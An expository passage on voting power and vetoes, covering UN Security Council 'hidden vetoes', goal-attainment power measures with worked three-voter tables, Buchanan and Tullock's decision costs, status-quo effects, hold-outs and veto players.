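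Countries also don't vote independently of one another. Hosli and colleagues used General Assembly votes from 1946 to 2002 to estimate how often the permanent members agree, and found that allowing for this made almost no difference to the Council's power to act. The United States, Britain and France tended to vote together, as did Russia and China, but the two groups tended to oppose each other, so the effects largely cancelled out. This only partly supports the calculation, because Hosli and colleagues still assumed that every country was equally likely to vote yes or no, whereas in practice diplomats can drop or rewrite a draft that has no chance of passing.

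Permanent members of the UN Security Council can also use their veto power without casting a veto. In 2004, France proposed a resolution on protecting children in armed conflict, based on a UN report that listed the countries affected. Britain and Russia objected because the list included Northern Ireland and Chechnya. Members privately agreed to change "armed conflicts" to "situations of concern", and the Council then adopted the resolution unanimously. Hosli and colleagues call this a "hidden veto", and add that elected members may not even raise a subject if they expect a veto. A model that covers only the voting would miss this use of power, which also doesn't appear in the official record.

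### Vetoes and sure goals

Goal-attainment power might be expected to score vetoes higher, because it gives weight to being able to reach a goal for certain. Suppose there are three voters, each voter assumes the others vote at random, and there is no discounting for delay. Under majority rule, each voter has a ¾ chance of being able to pass a proposal and the same chance of being able to defeat it. A dictator can do either for certain, while the other two voters each have a ½ chance of either. Under unanimity, every voter can defeat a proposal for certain but has only a ¼ chance of being able to pass it.

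| Total, in bits | Majority | Dictator | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, ζ = 1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Plain sum, ζ = 2 | 0.51 | −1 | 0.26 |
| Inequality-averse total, ζ = 1 | −1 | −1.32 | −1.26 |
| Inequality-averse total, ζ = 2 | −1.42 | −2.17 | −1.50 |

The plain sum still puts the dictator slightly ahead of unanimity when ζ = 1, but puts the dictator last when ζ = 2. Under the dictator, Ben and Carol each fall from 0 bits to −1, because a 50% chance at each of two goals now counts for less than certainty of one. Nobody can fall below 0 bits under unanimity, since each person always has one goal they can be sure of.

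The inequality-averse total, here with ξ = 1, puts dictatorship last at both values of ζ because it gives extra weight to the people with the least power. But the result is close when ζ = 1. On the shortfall measure used earlier, where lower is better, dictatorship scores 2.5 and unanimity 2.4. With four voters, the figures are 3.5 and 3.56, so unanimity comes last. When ζ = 2, dictatorship does worse than unanimity however many voters there are, because each person without a say adds a shortfall of 2, while each person with a veto adds less than 1.

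Heitzig and Potham's axioms exclude ζ = 1 and require that some goal already holds in every state. Adding one such goal to each person's list makes dictatorship and unanimity tie at ζ = 1 with three voters, but dictatorship still comes last at ζ = 2. The case against dictatorship therefore depends on the preference for goals that are sure to be met as well as on the aversion to inequality.

In the Security Council, however, a veto adds little goal-attainment power. With ζ = 2, a permanent member has 0.004 bits and an elected member has −0.07. When an elected member wants a resolution to fail, the resolution fails about 98% of the time, because nearly everything fails under the model's assumptions. A veto would only raise that chance to 100%. Coleman's measure shows a tenfold difference because it counts only proposals that would otherwise pass, which are the ones a veto is meant to stop.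 Goal-attainment power counts what Barry would call luck as part of elected members' power.

### What a veto protects

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock judged voting rules by the harm people suffer when others make a decision against their will and by the time and effort needed to reach agreement. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm, which is zero under unanimity, but increases the time and effort. The best rule has the lowest total of the two, so it may differ between choosing a picnic spot and taking someone's house.

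The sums of ψ ignore this distinction. So did the political scientist Douglas Rae in a 1969 paper, which looked for the rule that best protects an anonymous voter from disappointment. He counted supporting a proposal that fails as no better or worse than opposing one that passes. Suppose instead that the first costs a person 1 and the second costs L. The average cost to each of our three voters is then:

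- (1 + L)/8 under majority rule
- (1 + L)/6 under a dictator
- 3/8 under unanimity.

If L is 1, this gives the same ranking as the sum of ψ. If L is above 1.25, unanimity is better than dictatorship, and if L is above 2, unanimity is also better than majority rule. So whether everyone should have a veto depends on how much worse it is to suffer a change than to miss one.

But a change can also relieve a harm people already suffer. In *Political Argument* (1965), Barry imagined passengers in a railway compartment with no sign saying whether smoking is allowed. If smoking is allowed unless everyone agrees to ban it, one smoker can make the others breathe smoke. If it is banned unless everyone agrees to allow it, one non-smoker can stop the others from smoking. Each passenger has a veto in both cases, but the result depends on what happens when they can't agree. Coleman applied a similar point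 to public nuisances such as water pollution, which are hard to restrain when a group has little power to act.

The starting point can reverse the ranking even if we measure only people's power over their own lives. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol can each have one private choice, worth 1 bit. They hold a separate vote on each person's choice. That person votes to have it, and the other two vote by coin toss. The table shows the total bits of private choice they can expect to have afterwards.

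| Starting point | Majority | Dictator | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the choice, and a vote can remove it | 2.25 | 2 | 3 |
| Nobody has the choice, and a vote can grant it | 2.25 | 2 | 0.75 |

Unanimity, which gives everyone a veto, is the best rule for people who already have what they need and the worst for people who don't. A veto can protect a householder from eviction, but also a slave-owner from abolition. Majority rule and dictatorship each do equally well in both cases because neither favours the status quo.

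### Hold-outs and deadlock

Buchanan and Tullock's second kind of cost includes the trouble caused by people who hold out for a better deal. For example, a road might be worth 90 to a village but need the consent of three landowners, who would each lose 10. The village could pay each of them 20 and everyone would gain. But each owner knows that the road can't go ahead without them. If all three insist on 40 each, the price is 120 and nobody builds the road. This is why Buchanan and Tullock didn't recommend unanimity for most everyday decisions, although they treated it as an ideal for judging other rules.

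George Tsebelis, a critic of voting power indices, calls anyone whose agreement is necessary for a change a *veto player*. In general, the more veto players there are and the further apart their aims, the harder it is to change the status quo. Hosli and Dörfler (2017), in *Why is change so slow?*, argue that founders often deliberately make an institution hard to change because they fear that opponents will one day control it. The founders may then be unable to change it themselves.

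One example is the membership of the UN Security Council. Changing it means amending the UN Charter, which requires the approval of two-thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council. The UN had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, so 65 countries can block an amendment even if the permanent members support it. If each country voted by coin toss, the chance of reaching two-thirds would be about 1% with 51 members and about two in a million with 193. The same two-thirds rule is therefore a much greater obstacle when more countries vote independently. Real countries negotiate, so these figures don't predict whether reform will happen.

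Vetoes can therefore preserve people's power or stop them from gaining it, and a single pass-or-fail vote gives no way to tell which. Before a score can say much about a constitution, the model behind it needs to include at least the following:

- *What happens if nothing passes.* The model has to show how much power each person has under the status quo. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a veto over eviction from a veto over abolition.
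- *What proposals do to people.* This includes how large their losses are and what power they have afterwards. A vote to imprison someone and a vote on the colour of a fence can have exactly the same swings.
- *Who makes proposals, and what happens before a vote.* If one person controls the agenda, a veto lets others reject what that person offers but doesn't let them put forward anything else.
- *How people respond to the rule.* They may abstain, make deals, threaten one another or hold out for payment, and they may do so differently when the rule changes.
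- *Who can change the rule.* Under majority rule, two of our three voters could make themselves permanent joint rulers unless something stops them. In the Security Council, each permanent member can block any attempt to take away its veto.

Heitzig and Potham's long-term total could account for much of this, since it covers people's power at every future moment. If a majority could vote to take away Carol's private choice, her later loss would lower the total, so a system that maximised the total would have a reason to protect her. But it would have that reason only if its model included the later consequences of the vote. If the model ended when the votes were counted, majority rule would come first in every row of the goal-attainment table, whatever the majority later did to Carol.
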